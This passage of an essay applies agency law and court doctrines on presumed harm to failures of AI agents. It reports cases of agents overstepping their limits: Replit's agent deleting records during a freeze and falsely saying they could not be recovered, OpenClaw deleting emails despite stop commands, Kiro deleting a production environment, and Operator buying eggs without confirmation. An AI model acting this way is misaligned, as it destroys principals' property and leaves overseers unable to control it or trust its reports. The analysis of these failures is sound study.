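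An agent must act within its actual authority, which covers what it reasonably believes the principal wants done, judging by the principal's words and conduct. This includes steps the job needs but the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price. If the boss had set a limit of $100, the same choice would have been a breach.

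The duty to obey lawful instructions overlaps with the limits on the agent's authority, since an order to change nothing until Monday also removes the authority to make changes. Instructions are often ambiguous, so the agent must interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification.

The duty of **loyalty** requires the agent to put the principal's interests first in everything connected with the job. The agent may not profit personally from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

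**Care.** The agent must show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and more if it has special skills.

Alongside these comes a duty to tell the principal what he or she would want to know, which includes the agent's own breaches.

Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that someone with a delegated power is able to use it for more purposes than he is permitted to. This distinction is easy to miss with software, where "permission" usually means whatever a login allows. The token that the PocketOS agent found made it possible to delete a volume, but didn't give the agent the authority to do so.

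Under agency law, overstepping can itself have consequences. According to Desai and Riedl, a human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable for the deal, be denied reimbursement or lose pay already earned, and disloyalty can bring punitive damages. An assistant who ignored the $100 limit might have to pay the extra cost even if the document arrived on time.

None of these scholars thinks a court would hold an AI agent to such duties today. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and reports an apparent consensus that software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", although it adds "at present". Desai and Riedl argue against applying the law directly, because software can't consent to the relationship and doesn't fear paying damages. They treat the law as a list of harms to avoid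 and goals to meet, and look to engineering for ways to do so.

Others reach a similar position. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also point to the lack of consent. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, assign duties of loyalty and care to the person or company that operates the AI, and say the law on how these duties apply to computer systems is unsettled. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants conversational AI to meet such a standard but accepts that it currently owes its users no such duty. He suggests the companies that design and deploy it could owe the duty instead.

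The analogy is therefore more useful for classifying failures than for deciding who pays for them. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's warning that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If software counted as a legal agent, the victim of its worst breaches might have nobody to sue, since the software has no money. Air Canada tried a related defence after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, arguing that it was not liable for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" said. Desai and Riedl note that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

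### Incompetence, disobedience, disloyalty and concealment

| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Main duty | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Does an authorised job badly | Care | Gives a customer the wrong returns policy |
| Disobedience | Does something forbidden or never authorised | Authority and obedience | Issues a refund after an order not to |
| Disloyalty | Serves someone else's interests at the principal's expense | Loyalty | Recommends a loan because the lender pays the agent's developer |
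| Concealment | Hides or misstates what it did | Disclosure and honesty | Reports that a failed test passed |

Defenders of the breach view treat incompetence as routine and the other three kinds of breach as grave. Fiduciary law, which covers relationships of trust such as a doctor's with a patient, gives this view some support. Erickson stresses that fiduciaries can make honest mistakes, as any parent does, so long as they act in good faith.

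However, incompetence may be the more common problem in AI agents. Kolt contrasts a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense with an AI customer-service agent that gets a policy wrong because it lacks the ability to handle an unfamiliar situation. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue anything like self-interest.

But disloyalty doesn't require self-interest. A developer could build an agent that uses customers' confidential information to write advertising or train new models. The agent would gain nothing, but it would be working for someone other than its principal. Kolt mentions one possible response, a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty that would require an agent to explain how its actions served the user.

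Disobedience is harder to separate from incompetence. Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agent began deleting messages in bulk and ignored several commands to stop, until she shut the process down by hand. Huang also writes that the agent's memory system had dropped her original instruction, so the agent could no longer follow it, even though its behavior looks like flagrant disobedience.

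A defender should probably say that whether a breach occurred depends on what the agent did, not why. Yue had ruled out deletions and the agent made them, so she had lost control of her inbox whatever the cause. The cause still matters to whoever has to fix the agent, since a lost instruction calls for better memory, while one that the agent retained but overrode calls for different training.

Benthall and Shekman's list of possible duties for AI assistants also blurs the boundary between carelessness and disobedience. They put "adequate requests of user input" under care. On that reading, an agent that fails to ask a sensible question has done its job badly, but it has disobeyed only if its principal had told it to ask.

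### Replit, Kiro and Operator

Huang retells a Fortune report about the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was building a prototype with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Lemkin set limits and wrote the important ones in capital letters, and for eight days the agent did reasonably well. On the ninth day, during a freeze on changes, it deleted 1,206 records of business executives. It also fabricated 4,000 user records and, when Lemkin asked whether the deleted data could be recovered, falsely said no.

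The deletion was disobedience on any reasonable reading of a freeze. The false answer is harder to classify. If nothing available to the agent showed that a recovery was possible, it made a mistake, but if it had that information, the answer was concealment. Huang writes that the agent made up the records to cover the damage, but the fake records alone can't prove that motive. Kolt says that what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately are open scientific questions.

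The false answer was dangerous whatever produced it, because if Lemkin had believed it and given up, a recoverable loss would have become permanent. This is a good reason to treat false reports about damage as grave even when the damage is slight. Under the irreparability view, by contrast, the deletion was routine because the data was recovered.

The Kiro outage of December 2025 is more contested. In the press account that Huang follows, Amazon had set a target for engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. The tool then decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which caused the outage. Huang argues that the engineers had authorised help with coding, but nobody had authorised the tool to judge that destroying a production environment was the right repair.

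Amazon rejected this account in February 2026, after the Financial Times reported the outage. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said the outage affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. It has since required peer review for access to production systems.

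Both accounts could be largely true, because Amazon explains why nothing stopped the deletion, not whether Kiro was authorised to make it. Being able to delete the environment didn't by itself give Kiro the authority to do so. If it was a live service and Amazon normally required a second person's approval, a competent engineer with the same task and access would almost certainly not have thought the company wanted it deleted. But if the engineer using Kiro had told it to rebuild whatever it needed to, Kiro's action might have been authorised and merely careless, and that engineer would have been the one who overstepped. The public accounts don't give the instruction, so this case can't be classified with confidence under the breach view.

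OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, provides a much clearer example of a breach. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2025 Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler about Operator spending $31 on a dozen eggs. Fowler had asked it to find cheap eggs available for delivery. It bought some with his stored payment card, although OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

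The assistant who spent $150 on FedEx spent nearly five times as much but was probably within his or her authority, because the job was to send the document. A request to find eggs doesn't include buying them, and the promised confirmation should have removed any doubt. If the amount spent drew the line, the FedEx charge would be the more serious case, though few people would call either sum catastrophic.

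### The argument from luck

Defenders of the breach view also point to the agent that issued the same deletion command at firms with and without a backup. If the agent couldn't tell which firms had one, only luck made one deletion a nuisance and the other a disaster, so the resulting harm is a poor measure of how badly the agent failed.

The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed the human version of this puzzle, called moral luck, in papers from 1976. Nagel observed that people blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless one who meets nobody, even though they also think it unfair to judge people for what they can't control. He didn't claim to have resolved the conflict. Williams described a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own and will rightly feel something about it that no bystander would, which suggests that outcomes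 matter to people even when no one is to blame.

The argument is easier to apply to software than to drivers, because no two drivers are careless in exactly the same way. An engineer can give the same model the same instructions on two systems that are identical except that one has a backup the agent can't detect.

But only the part of the outcome that the agent couldn't know about counts as luck. An agent that tests a backup before deleting the original deserves credit for its care when the restoration works. The PocketOS agent deserved no such credit, because Railway recovered the data.

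The argument from luck also doesn't establish the breach view by itself. It shows that actual damage is a poor measure of an agent's failure, but using expected loss removes luck just as well. Kaplan and Garrick's curves would give two identical deletions the same risk, whether or not the agent had authority to make them. An agent that recklessly deletes a database it was authorised to delete can be as lucky with the backup as one that breached a freeze. Defenders of the breach view still have to show that overstepping matters in itself, which depends on the earlier arguments about control.

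Luck should affect compensation, however, because the purpose of compensation is to make up for what people have actually lost. Suppose an agent makes the same unauthorised deletion at 100 firms. Ninety-nine restore their data for $20,000 each, and the other loses $5 million. The average loss is $69,800. If the agent's supplier paid every firm that amount, 99 firms would each make a profit of $49,800 and the last would be about $4.93 million short.

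Under the liability rules that Gabison and Xian describe, a principal who chooses an agent without reasonable care is liable for negligent selection only if that failure harms a third party. The rule for negligent supervision is similar, though it can also extend to unreasonable risks. A firm that carelessly deploys a dangerous agent may therefore owe nothing if no one is harmed, even though it has good reason to stop using the agent.

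So the supplier in the example could sensibly treat all 100 deletions as equally serious when deciding whether to withdraw the model, and still pay one firm 250 times as much as each of the others.

### Small breaches and ruinous mistakes

The obvious objection to the breach view is that it treats minor breaches as grave. Fowler's eggs would count as grave, and so would an agent's use of an exclamation mark after its principal had banned them. An owner who investigated every such breach would soon stop reading the reports because there would be too many.

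A defender of this view can answer the example of the eggs but not, I think, that of the exclamation mark. Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase, so if it failed to ask about eggs, it might also fail to ask about a laptop. OpenAI had good reason to find out why, although nobody needed to compensate Fowler for more than the price of some groceries. The ban on the exclamation mark protected nothing of value, so even a complete failure to observe it wouldn't matter much. The cases differ in what each limit protects, and judging that means judging possible harm, so defenders who rely on this difference are using severity to help draw the line.

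Defenders of this view could try to avoid this problem by ranking breaches by clarity. Breaking an express prohibition would be worst, acting without permission less serious, and misreading an ambiguous request least serious. The ranking helps in working out what went wrong, but the ban on exclamation marks is as clear as a freeze on changes to a database, so the ranking would treat both breaches as equally serious.

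The view has the opposite fault with mistakes inside an agent's authority. Under it, these mistakes count as routine however large the loss. Kolt borrows a test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Suppose a shopkeeper gives an agent her entire savings and that instruction, and the agent spends the money on garden furniture that nobody buys. She has lost her savings, but the agent has broken no rule. As Desai and Riedl explain, principals who grant wide discretion are bound by reasonable decisions that they later regret.

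The duty of care might cover her case if a competent buyer would have known that the furniture wouldn't sell. But then every careless mistake would count as a breach, including the wrong returns policy, and this would erase the line between incompetence and disobedience. If only ruinous carelessness counts, the line depends on the size of the loss rather than on the kind of breach.

A developer could also easily reduce the number of breaches an agent commits without changing the agent. If its customers accepted terms that authorise "any action reasonably related to the task", many deletions that used to be breaches would become authorised mistakes. Huang argues that when nobody can specify the expected outcome of an open-ended request, the user has granted a licence rather than delegated a task. He adds that a user can approve 47 separate operations without seeing where they lead, so a series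 of authorised steps may still end in a result that nobody wanted.

Disobedience is also sometimes right. Suppose an agent told to change nothing finds that a server is publishing customers' medical records, can't reach anyone, and takes the server offline. Human agents have some room to depart from an instruction when they reasonably infer that the principal would want them to, and it would be odd to put this agent in the same category as Replit's. But a developer who trains agents to make such exceptions will also get some agents that make them wrongly, and the PocketOS agent was also trying to fix something.

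A firm could meet some of these objections by keeping its list of serious prohibitions short. It might forbid deleting customer data, paying new suppliers without approval and falsely reporting that work is complete, and investigate any breach whether or not it caused a loss. The rule about exclamation marks could go in a style guide. To protect the shopkeeper's savings, someone would still have to set a limit on the agent's spending.

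## When courts presume harm

American criminal courts have spent decades deciding which failures are so serious that nobody has to prove that they caused harm. The best-known cases concern defence lawyers, who owe their clients the loyalty, care and obedience that agency law expects of anyone acting for a principal. When a lawyer fails and a jury convicts the client, the client can ask a court to set the conviction aside.

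Judges usually require proof of prejudice, meaning that the lawyer's failure harmed the client's chance of a better outcome. Sometimes they presume prejudice instead. The other side may try to disprove the harm if the presumption is rebuttable, but not if it is conclusive.

### Ordinary mistakes by a lawyer

David Washington pleaded guilty in Florida to three murders. At his sentencing hearing, his lawyer called no character witnesses and offered no psychiatric report, and the judge sentenced him to death. Washington argued that this lack of preparation had denied him the effective help of a lawyer, which the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees.

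He lost, and the Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Washington* (1984) set the test that courts still apply to most such claims. The defendant must first show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. Judges must avoid hindsight and strongly presume that the lawyer acted competently. The defendant must then show a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors, meaning one high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

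The Court gave no percentage for its standard, but it rejected both an easier test and a harder one. It would be too easy to require only that the error had some conceivable effect, because almost anything a lawyer does would meet that test, and too hard to require that the error more likely than not changed the result. A defendant who would have had a one-in-three chance of acquittal with a missing witness's testimony might therefore meet the Court's standard, despite failing the harder test.

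Washington's new lawyers had gathered the evidence that his first lawyer had not looked for. It showed that many people thought he was generally a good person and that he had been under considerable stress. The Court thought this evidence would have made very little difference, and that using it might have let the prosecution bring in his criminal record.

The Supreme Court required proof of prejudice because lawyers' errors vary endlessly and are as likely to be harmless as harmful. Judges can't classify them in advance by likely harm, or define them precisely enough to tell lawyers what to avoid. Not calling a witness may be negligent in one trial and brilliant in another. The Court also told judges they could reject a claim for lack of prejudice without evaluating the lawyer's performance, since their job was not to grade lawyers.

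Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that proof of harm may be missing because the lawyer was incompetent. If nobody interviewed a witness, the record won't show what that witness would have said. The objection is weaker in Washington's own case, where later courts could read the evidence his lawyer had not gathered, but many prisoners have no new lawyer to collect any.

Few defendants pass the test. *Disaggregating Ineffective Assistance of Counsel Doctrine* (Primus, 2020) cites a study of 4,000 appellate decisions in which courts found a lawyer ineffective about 3.9% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the other claims deserved to succeed, because a convicted person has every reason to raise a claim, even a weak one.

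### When no lawyer could have helped

The Court decided Harrison Cronic's case on the same day as Washington's. Prosecutors accused Cronic of moving more than $9 million in bad cheques between banks in Florida and Oklahoma. His lawyer withdrew shortly before trial. The judge appointed a young property lawyer who had never tried a case before a jury and gave him 25 days to prepare, although the government had investigated for four and a half years. Cronic received a 25-year sentence. An appeals court reversed his conviction without identifying any mistake by the new lawyer, because it thought the circumstances made a proper defence impossible.

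The Supreme Court's *United States v. Cronic* (1984) rejected that reasoning but accepted that some circumstances justify a presumption. Courts presume prejudice if the defendant has no lawyer at a critical stage, or if the lawyer entirely fails to test the prosecution's case. They also presume it if the defendant has a lawyer but even a fully competent one would be very unlikely to help effectively.

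The Court's example of hopeless circumstances was *Powell v. Alabama* (1932). Six days before several young men went on trial on a capital charge, the judge appointed every lawyer in town to represent them, but in practice none of them did. On the morning of the trial, an unprepared lawyer from Tennessee took the case with whatever help the local bar could offer. The Court did not examine how well he performed.

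Cronic's situation was much less extreme. Nobody disputed that the cheques had moved between the banks, so his lawyer mainly had to contest whether Cronic intended to defraud anyone. The government had also organised and summarised the records, which made the lawyer's work easier. The Court left Cronic free to argue that particular mistakes had harmed him.

The Supreme Court justified the presumption partly on grounds of cost, reasoning that where prejudice is very likely, arguing about it in each case isn't worth the expense. Suppose that an inquiry into prejudice costs $20,000 and an unnecessary retrial costs $100,000. If 95% of failures of some kind cause prejudice, a court that always presumes it will waste $100,000 in one case out of 20, or $5,000 per case on average, which is less than the cost of an inquiry. If only half of them do, presuming prejudice wastes $50,000 per case on average,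 and an inquiry is cheaper. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that an inquiry always finds the right answer.

In Washington's case, the Supreme Court added that failures such as denying someone a lawyer are easy to identify and, because the state is directly responsible, easy for the state to prevent. The opinion in Cronic's case gives responsibility less weight. A short deadline does not trigger the presumption merely because a judge imposed it. A lawyer's conflict of interest can trigger a presumption even though the lawyer created the conflict. The two opinions are compatible if responsibility for a failure affects how easily the state can prevent it but not how likely it is to do harm.

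In *Bell v. Cone* (2002), the Supreme Court kept the presumption narrow. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, Gary Cone claimed that his lawyer had presented neither mitigating evidence nor a closing argument when a jury was deciding whether to sentence him to death. The Court held that Cone had to prove prejudice because his lawyer had failed at specific points, not throughout the hearing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained soon afterwards that the presumption requires a complete failure to contest the case, and that the difference between this and an ordinary error is "not of degree but of kind".

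The distinction is less clear than that phrase suggests, because a lawyer who keeps leaving out arguments will at some point have contested nothing. Courts also disagree about how much it matters that the lawyer was present. Criminal Legal News describes a case in which the Seventh Circuit, another appeals court, found that a lawyer had abandoned a client at sentencing despite being in the room.

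### Divided loyalty and ignored instructions

John Sullivan shared two lawyers with two other men whom Pennsylvania had charged with the same murders. Sullivan went on trial first, and his lawyers called no witnesses. The jury convicted him, but the other two won acquittals at later trials. One of the lawyers recalled that he had not wanted to expose the defence witnesses before those trials.

In *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who did not object at trial must show that the lawyer actually served conflicting interests and that the conflict affected the lawyer's work. The defendant does not have to show that the conflict changed the verdict. Sullivan might succeed by proving that his lawyers chose not to call a witness in order to protect their other two clients, without proving that the jury would have believed the witness.

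In Washington's case, the Supreme Court called this a more limited presumption and explained why it applies to conflicts. Loyalty is perhaps a lawyer's most basic duty, and nobody can measure how the lawyer might have conducted the defence without the conflict. Lawyers must also avoid conflicts, and judges can often ask about them early. But if a lawyer objects to a conflict in time and the judge makes the lawyer carry on without looking into it, an appeals court reverses the conviction automatically under *Holloway v. Arkansas* (1978).

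Courts can presume harm when a lawyer disobeys a client, as they can when a lawyer is disloyal. Gilberto Garza signed two plea agreements in Idaho that waived his right to appeal, then told his lawyer that he wanted to appeal. The lawyer did not file a notice of appeal because he thought the waivers made it pointless. In *Garza v. Idaho* (2019), the Supreme Court presumed prejudice and did not require Garza to show that an appeal had any prospect of success.

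The majority reasoned that the lawyer had deprived Garza of an entire proceeding. Filing a notice of appeal is a formality that requires no strategy, and no waiver rules out every possible claim. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, would have required Garza to identify a claim that the waivers left open or a defect in the plea agreements themselves. The majority counted losing the chance to be heard by a court as the harm, while Thomas looked for the loss of a successful appeal, which Garza probably never had.

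Louisiana charged Robert McCoy with killing three members of his estranged wife's family. McCoy insisted that he had been out of the state, but his lawyer thought the evidence against him was overwhelming and overrode him on a larger matter, whether to admit the killings. Despite McCoy's repeated objections, the lawyer told the jury that McCoy had killed all three, hoping the admission would persuade them to spare his life, but they sentenced him to death.

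In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because McCoy's lawyer had conceded guilt against McCoy's wishes. The Court did not ask whether a different defence would have worked. A lawyer manages the defence, but the client decides its objective, including whether to maintain his innocence. The concession therefore violated McCoy's rights even though it was probably the strategy most likely to keep him alive.

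Fourteen years earlier, in *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), the Court had considered another lawyer who conceded his client's guilt to try to avoid a death sentence. The lawyer had explained the plan several times to his client, Joe Elton Nixon, who neither agreed nor objected. The Court refused to presume prejudice. Both lawyers told their juries similar things, and both clients were sentenced to death. The deciding difference was therefore that McCoy had told his lawyer not to concede guilt.

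Courts do not presume harm every time a lawyer ignores a client's instruction. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a lawyer handling an appeal need not raise every nonfrivolous argument the client wants raised. The client decides whether to plead guilty, testify or appeal, while the lawyer decides most tactical questions. A lawyer can therefore disregard a client's emphatic wish about which argument to lead with and still provide effective assistance.

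### Errors at the trial itself

Courts once gave defendants a new trial for almost any mistake by a judge or prosecutor. Greabe (2016), in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited*, traces the practice to nineteenth-century England. Parliament tried to stop it in 1873 for civil cases and in 1907 for criminal ones, but English judges largely ignored both statutes. American appeals courts did much the same. The Supreme Court later wrote that criminal trials in many states had become a contest in planting errors that could overturn a conviction, and that both sides repeated the contest at the retrial.

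The modern rule comes from *Chapman v. California* (1967), in which a prosecutor had invited the jury to treat the defendants' silence as evidence of guilt. The Supreme Court held that a constitutional error does not always require a new trial. The conviction stands if the state proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, meaning that it did not contribute to the verdict. California couldn't prove this, so the defendants won.

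The *Chapman* rule amounts to a rebuttable presumption of harm, with the burden of proof on the prosecution rather than on the defendant, as in *Strickland*. If an appeals court can't tell whether an error made any difference, the defendant should win if the prosecutor made the error but will usually lose if the defence lawyer made it.

*Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) divided constitutional errors into two classes. A trial error happens while the parties present the case to the jury, so a court can weigh it against the rest of the evidence. A structural error, such as a biased judge, affects the framework of the trial and leaves a court with nothing reliable to weigh it against. If the defence objects to a structural error in time and raises it on direct appeal, the court generally reverses without asking about its effect, which makes the presumption of harm conclusive.

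### Why harm sometimes needs no proof

Courts don't treat every structural error this way for the same reason. The Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017) identifies at least three:

- **The right protects another interest.** Defendants who represent themselves usually make a conviction more likely. The right to do so exists because people may choose how to defend their own liberty, so a judge who refuses cannot excuse the refusal by pointing out that a lawyer did a better job.
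- **The effect is too hard to measure.** If a judge wrongly prevents a defendant from hiring a chosen lawyer, nobody can reconstruct the trial that lawyer would have conducted. The state could almost never prove the error harmless, so it would be wasteful to let it try.
- **The trial is always unfair.** A poor defendant whom the state denies a lawyer has not had a fair trial. Nor has a defendant whose judge fails to tell the jury that it must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

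The Court added that these categories are not rigid and that several may apply to the same error. An error can also be structural without making every trial unfair.

The cost calculation about retrials explains some of these presumptions better than others. If a type of error always makes a trial unfair, an inquiry into harm wastes money because the answer is already known. An inquiry is also a poor use of money if nobody can measure the error's effect, since the answer will be unreliable. But the calculation doesn't explain why courts presume harm when a judge denies a defendant self-representation. Even if a court could establish cheaply and with certainty that the defendant would have lost either way, the judge would still have taken away a choice that belonged to the defendant.

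### An objection that comes five years late

Kentel Weaver was 16 when police linked him to the fatal shooting of a 15-year-old boy in Boston. He had dropped a distinctive hat as he fled, and he later confessed. There were too many potential jurors for the courtroom, so for two days of jury selection a court officer turned away the public, including Weaver's mother and her minister. His lawyer mistakenly thought this was lawful and did not object.

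A closed courtroom is a structural error, and Weaver would generally have won a new trial if his lawyer had objected and raised the issue on direct appeal. But Weaver first complained five years after his conviction, by arguing that his lawyer had been ineffective. The Supreme Court held that he therefore had to show a reasonable probability that the verdict would otherwise have been different. It assumed, without deciding, that he could also win by showing that the closure had made his trial fundamentally unfair. He could show neither, because the courtroom had been open for the evidence, nobody suggested that a juror had lied, and the case against him was strong.

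The Court's reasons concerned timing more than evidence. When a lawyer objects at once, the judge can open the doors or explain why they must stay shut. A late complaint takes away that chance and weakens the finality of verdicts, and by then witnesses have forgotten things and evidence may have disappeared. Structural errors don't always make a trial unfair, and public access to a courtroom protects the press and the public as well as the accused.

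Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justice Elena Kagan, pointed out that the Court had called this error structural largely because nobody can measure its effects. Neither the state nor a prisoner can therefore prove whether a closed courtroom made a difference. Breyer would have presumed prejudice whenever a lawyer's incompetence led to a structural error. Justice Samuel Alito replied, in effect, that a court reviewing a closed courtroom begins with a violation and asks whether it was harmless, whereas a lawyer's poor work doesn't violate the Sixth Amendment until it has prejudiced the client.

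Breyer is right about the evidence, which does not improve when the burden of proof shifts to the prisoner. Alito's argument explains why the doctrines differ, but not how a prisoner could ever meet that burden. The majority in effect decided that when nobody can know whether an error did harm, the side that waited to object should lose. The ruling may not extend much further. SCOTUSblog noted that the Court confined it to the narrow context of the case, and the majority left open what would happen if a lawyer had failed to object to another kind of error, such as a biased judge.

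The table sets out what each kind of failure requires a defendant to prove about harm.

| Failure | Case | What the defendant must prove about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error by the defence lawyer | *Strickland* | A reasonable probability of a different result |
| Lawyer serves conflicting interests, with no objection at trial | *Cuyler* | An effect on the lawyer's work, but not on the result |
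| Lawyer ignores an instruction to appeal | *Garza* | Only that the client would have appealed |
| No lawyer at a critical stage, or one who contests nothing | *Cronic*, *Bell* | Nothing |
| Lawyer concedes guilt against the client's express wishes | *McCoy* | Nothing |
| Constitutional trial error, with a timely objection | *Chapman* | Nothing, but the state may prove the error harmless |
| Structural error, with a timely objection and appeal | *Fulminante*, *Weaver* | Nothing, and the state may not try to prove it harmless |
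| Closed jury selection, first raised as a lawyer's failure | *Weaver* | A reasonable probability of a different result or, the Court assumed, an unfair trial |

### Trustees who deal with themselves

Trust law offers a much older model. A trustee manages property for somebody else, the beneficiary, and may not buy that property or sell their own property to the trust. If the trustee does either, the beneficiary can have the deal undone. The court will not ask whether the price was fair or the trustee was honest, so lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule.

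Suppose a trust owns a house worth $400,000 and the trustee buys it for $420,000. The trust is $20,000 better off, but the beneficiary can still reverse the sale. If the trustee has resold the house for $500,000, the beneficiary can usually claim the $80,000 profit instead. The trustee can avoid either outcome by getting permission in advance from the person who set up the trust, a court, or beneficiaries who know all the facts.

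The English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726) applied the same strictness where the trust could not have lost anything. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child, and the landlord refused to renew it for the child. The trustee then took the lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered him to hand over the lease and its profits, although this made the trustee the only person who could not have it. He feared that if trustees could keep such leases, few would be renewed for children.

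That fear explains why the rule is conclusive. The trustee controls the negotiations and the records, so a dishonest one can make a bad deal look fair, and a beneficiary may never learn there was anything to question. The rule is meant to remove the temptation, and it can do that only if proving a fair price is no defence.

The legal historian John Langbein argued in 2005 that the rule is outdated because it dates from a time when English courts of equity were bad at finding facts, and that it now prevents deals that would benefit everyone. He would replace the conclusive presumption with a rebuttable one, letting a trustee keep a transaction by proving that it was in the beneficiary's best interest. American company directors can similarly defend a deal with their own firm by proving that it was fair. Melanie Leslie replied the same year that beneficiaries are usually in a much weaker position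 than shareholders, who can often sell their shares and also benefit from market scrutiny of the company. Which of them is right depends on how well a court can reconstruct a deal from records that the trustee kept.

### Presumed harm, fault and causation

Other legal presumptions resemble these but fill a different gap in the evidence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper window of a shop in Liverpool and injured a man in the street, who had no idea how it had happened. The court let a jury infer that the dealer had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows when handled with care. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The man still had to prove that the barrel hurt him, but he didn't have to prove fault directly.

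In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California negligently fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. His injury was plain, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet had come from. The court presumed causation and required each hunter to prove that he had not fired it.

A presumption of harm, by contrast, applies only after the claimant has proved the misconduct. A beneficiary who wants to undo a trustee's purchase has to show what the trustee did, but not that it caused harm. The Supreme Court requires judges to presume that a defence lawyer acted competently, so a client has to prove the lawyer's failure before harm can be presumed.

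Harm and causation are harder to separate in criminal appeals. The jury is known to have convicted the defendant, but it is uncertain whether the error contributed, which looks like a question of causation. Whether a court is presuming harm or causation depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm is the conviction, *Cronic* presumes that the error contributed to it. If the harm is the loss of a fair trial, the causal link is obvious and the Court presumes the harm itself. McCoy's case fits neither description well, because the harm was that somebody else made his decision, and that needed no presumption.

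### What the size of the loss changes

Whether courts presume harm depends on the kind of failure, not the severity of the sentence. The appeals court in Cronic's case had counted the gravity of the charge among five reasons for presuming that he had no effective defence. The Supreme Court answered that gravity may affect what a competent lawyer ought to do, but does not alone make effective help unlikely. It cited *Avery v. Alabama* (1940), a capital case in which a court appointed lawyers three days before trial. Harm was not presumed there because the evidence and witnesses were close at hand. Washington also had to prove prejudice although he faced execution, but a defendant whose lawyer ignores an instruction to appeal does not have to prove it, even if the prison sentence is short.

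The likelihood of harm still influences which kinds of failure get a presumption. Courts presume prejudice when a defendant has no lawyer largely because this so often does damage. A category of failure partly replaces an estimate of probability, so a judge doesn't have to make the estimate again in every case. The Court refused to use categories for ordinary mistakes because they are a poor guide to whether those mistakes caused harm. For rights such as self-representation, the presumption doesn't rest on an estimate of harm, because the defendant lost the right itself.

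The size of the stakes still matters at other points. Under *Scott v. Illinois* (1979), a poor person on trial for a minor offence has a constitutional right to a free lawyer only if the court actually imposes a jail sentence. A court can also presume harm and still order a fairly modest remedy, because the remedy depends on what the failure took away. Garza got the appeal he had missed, not a new trial. In *Waller v. Georgia* (1984), a Georgia judge had wrongly closed a week-long hearing about evidence. The Supreme Court ordered a new public hearing, with a new trial only if that hearing came out differently.

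### Whether the categories are stable

The Supreme Court has moved the boundary between structural and ordinary errors. In 1967, *Chapman* listed the use of a forced confession among the errors that could never be harmless. In 1991, *Fulminante* reclassified it as an ordinary error, which the state could try to prove harmless, though nothing about forced confessions had changed. A different majority of the justices found that Arizona had failed to prove the error harmless in that case.

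Greabe calls the result an "easily manipulated jurisprudence of labels" and lists many other critics. David McCord argued that the division is inherently flawed and has proved unworkable. Charles Ogletree objected that it focuses too much on whether the verdict was accurate, which is an odd way to judge a forced confession. Roger Fairfax criticized the Court for letting the state argue that an error was harmless when the judge kept the jury from deciding an element of the crime. The Court reverses automatically when the judge misdescribes reasonable doubt, though in both cases the jury has not properly found the defendant guilty.

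A more practical criticism, which Greabe attributes to Michael Coenen and others, is that judges who know a structural error means an automatic new trial have a reason to define the right narrowly and find no violation. A conclusive presumption can then protect fewer people than a rebuttable one would. *Bell* may be an example, since requiring a complete failure by the lawyer excludes nearly every case in which the lawyer appears and speaks, though the Court's stated reason was that anything less is an ordinary error.

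Primus makes almost the opposite complaint, that courts have overlooked distinctions the Supreme Court already drew. She sorts lawyers' failures by whether the lawyer or the system caused them, and by whether they are isolated or affect the whole case. On her reading, the two-part test from Washington's case applies only to isolated failures that are the lawyer's own fault. Part-time public defenders in New Orleans once had caseloads equivalent to almost 19,000 cases a year each, which left about seven minutes per case. Even a skilled lawyer could not make up for that, and a court that examines such a lawyer's decisions one at a time will not identify the caseload as the cause. Her scheme would give more defendants a presumption of harm, but judges would have to decide when a caseload is too heavy for any lawyer to handle.

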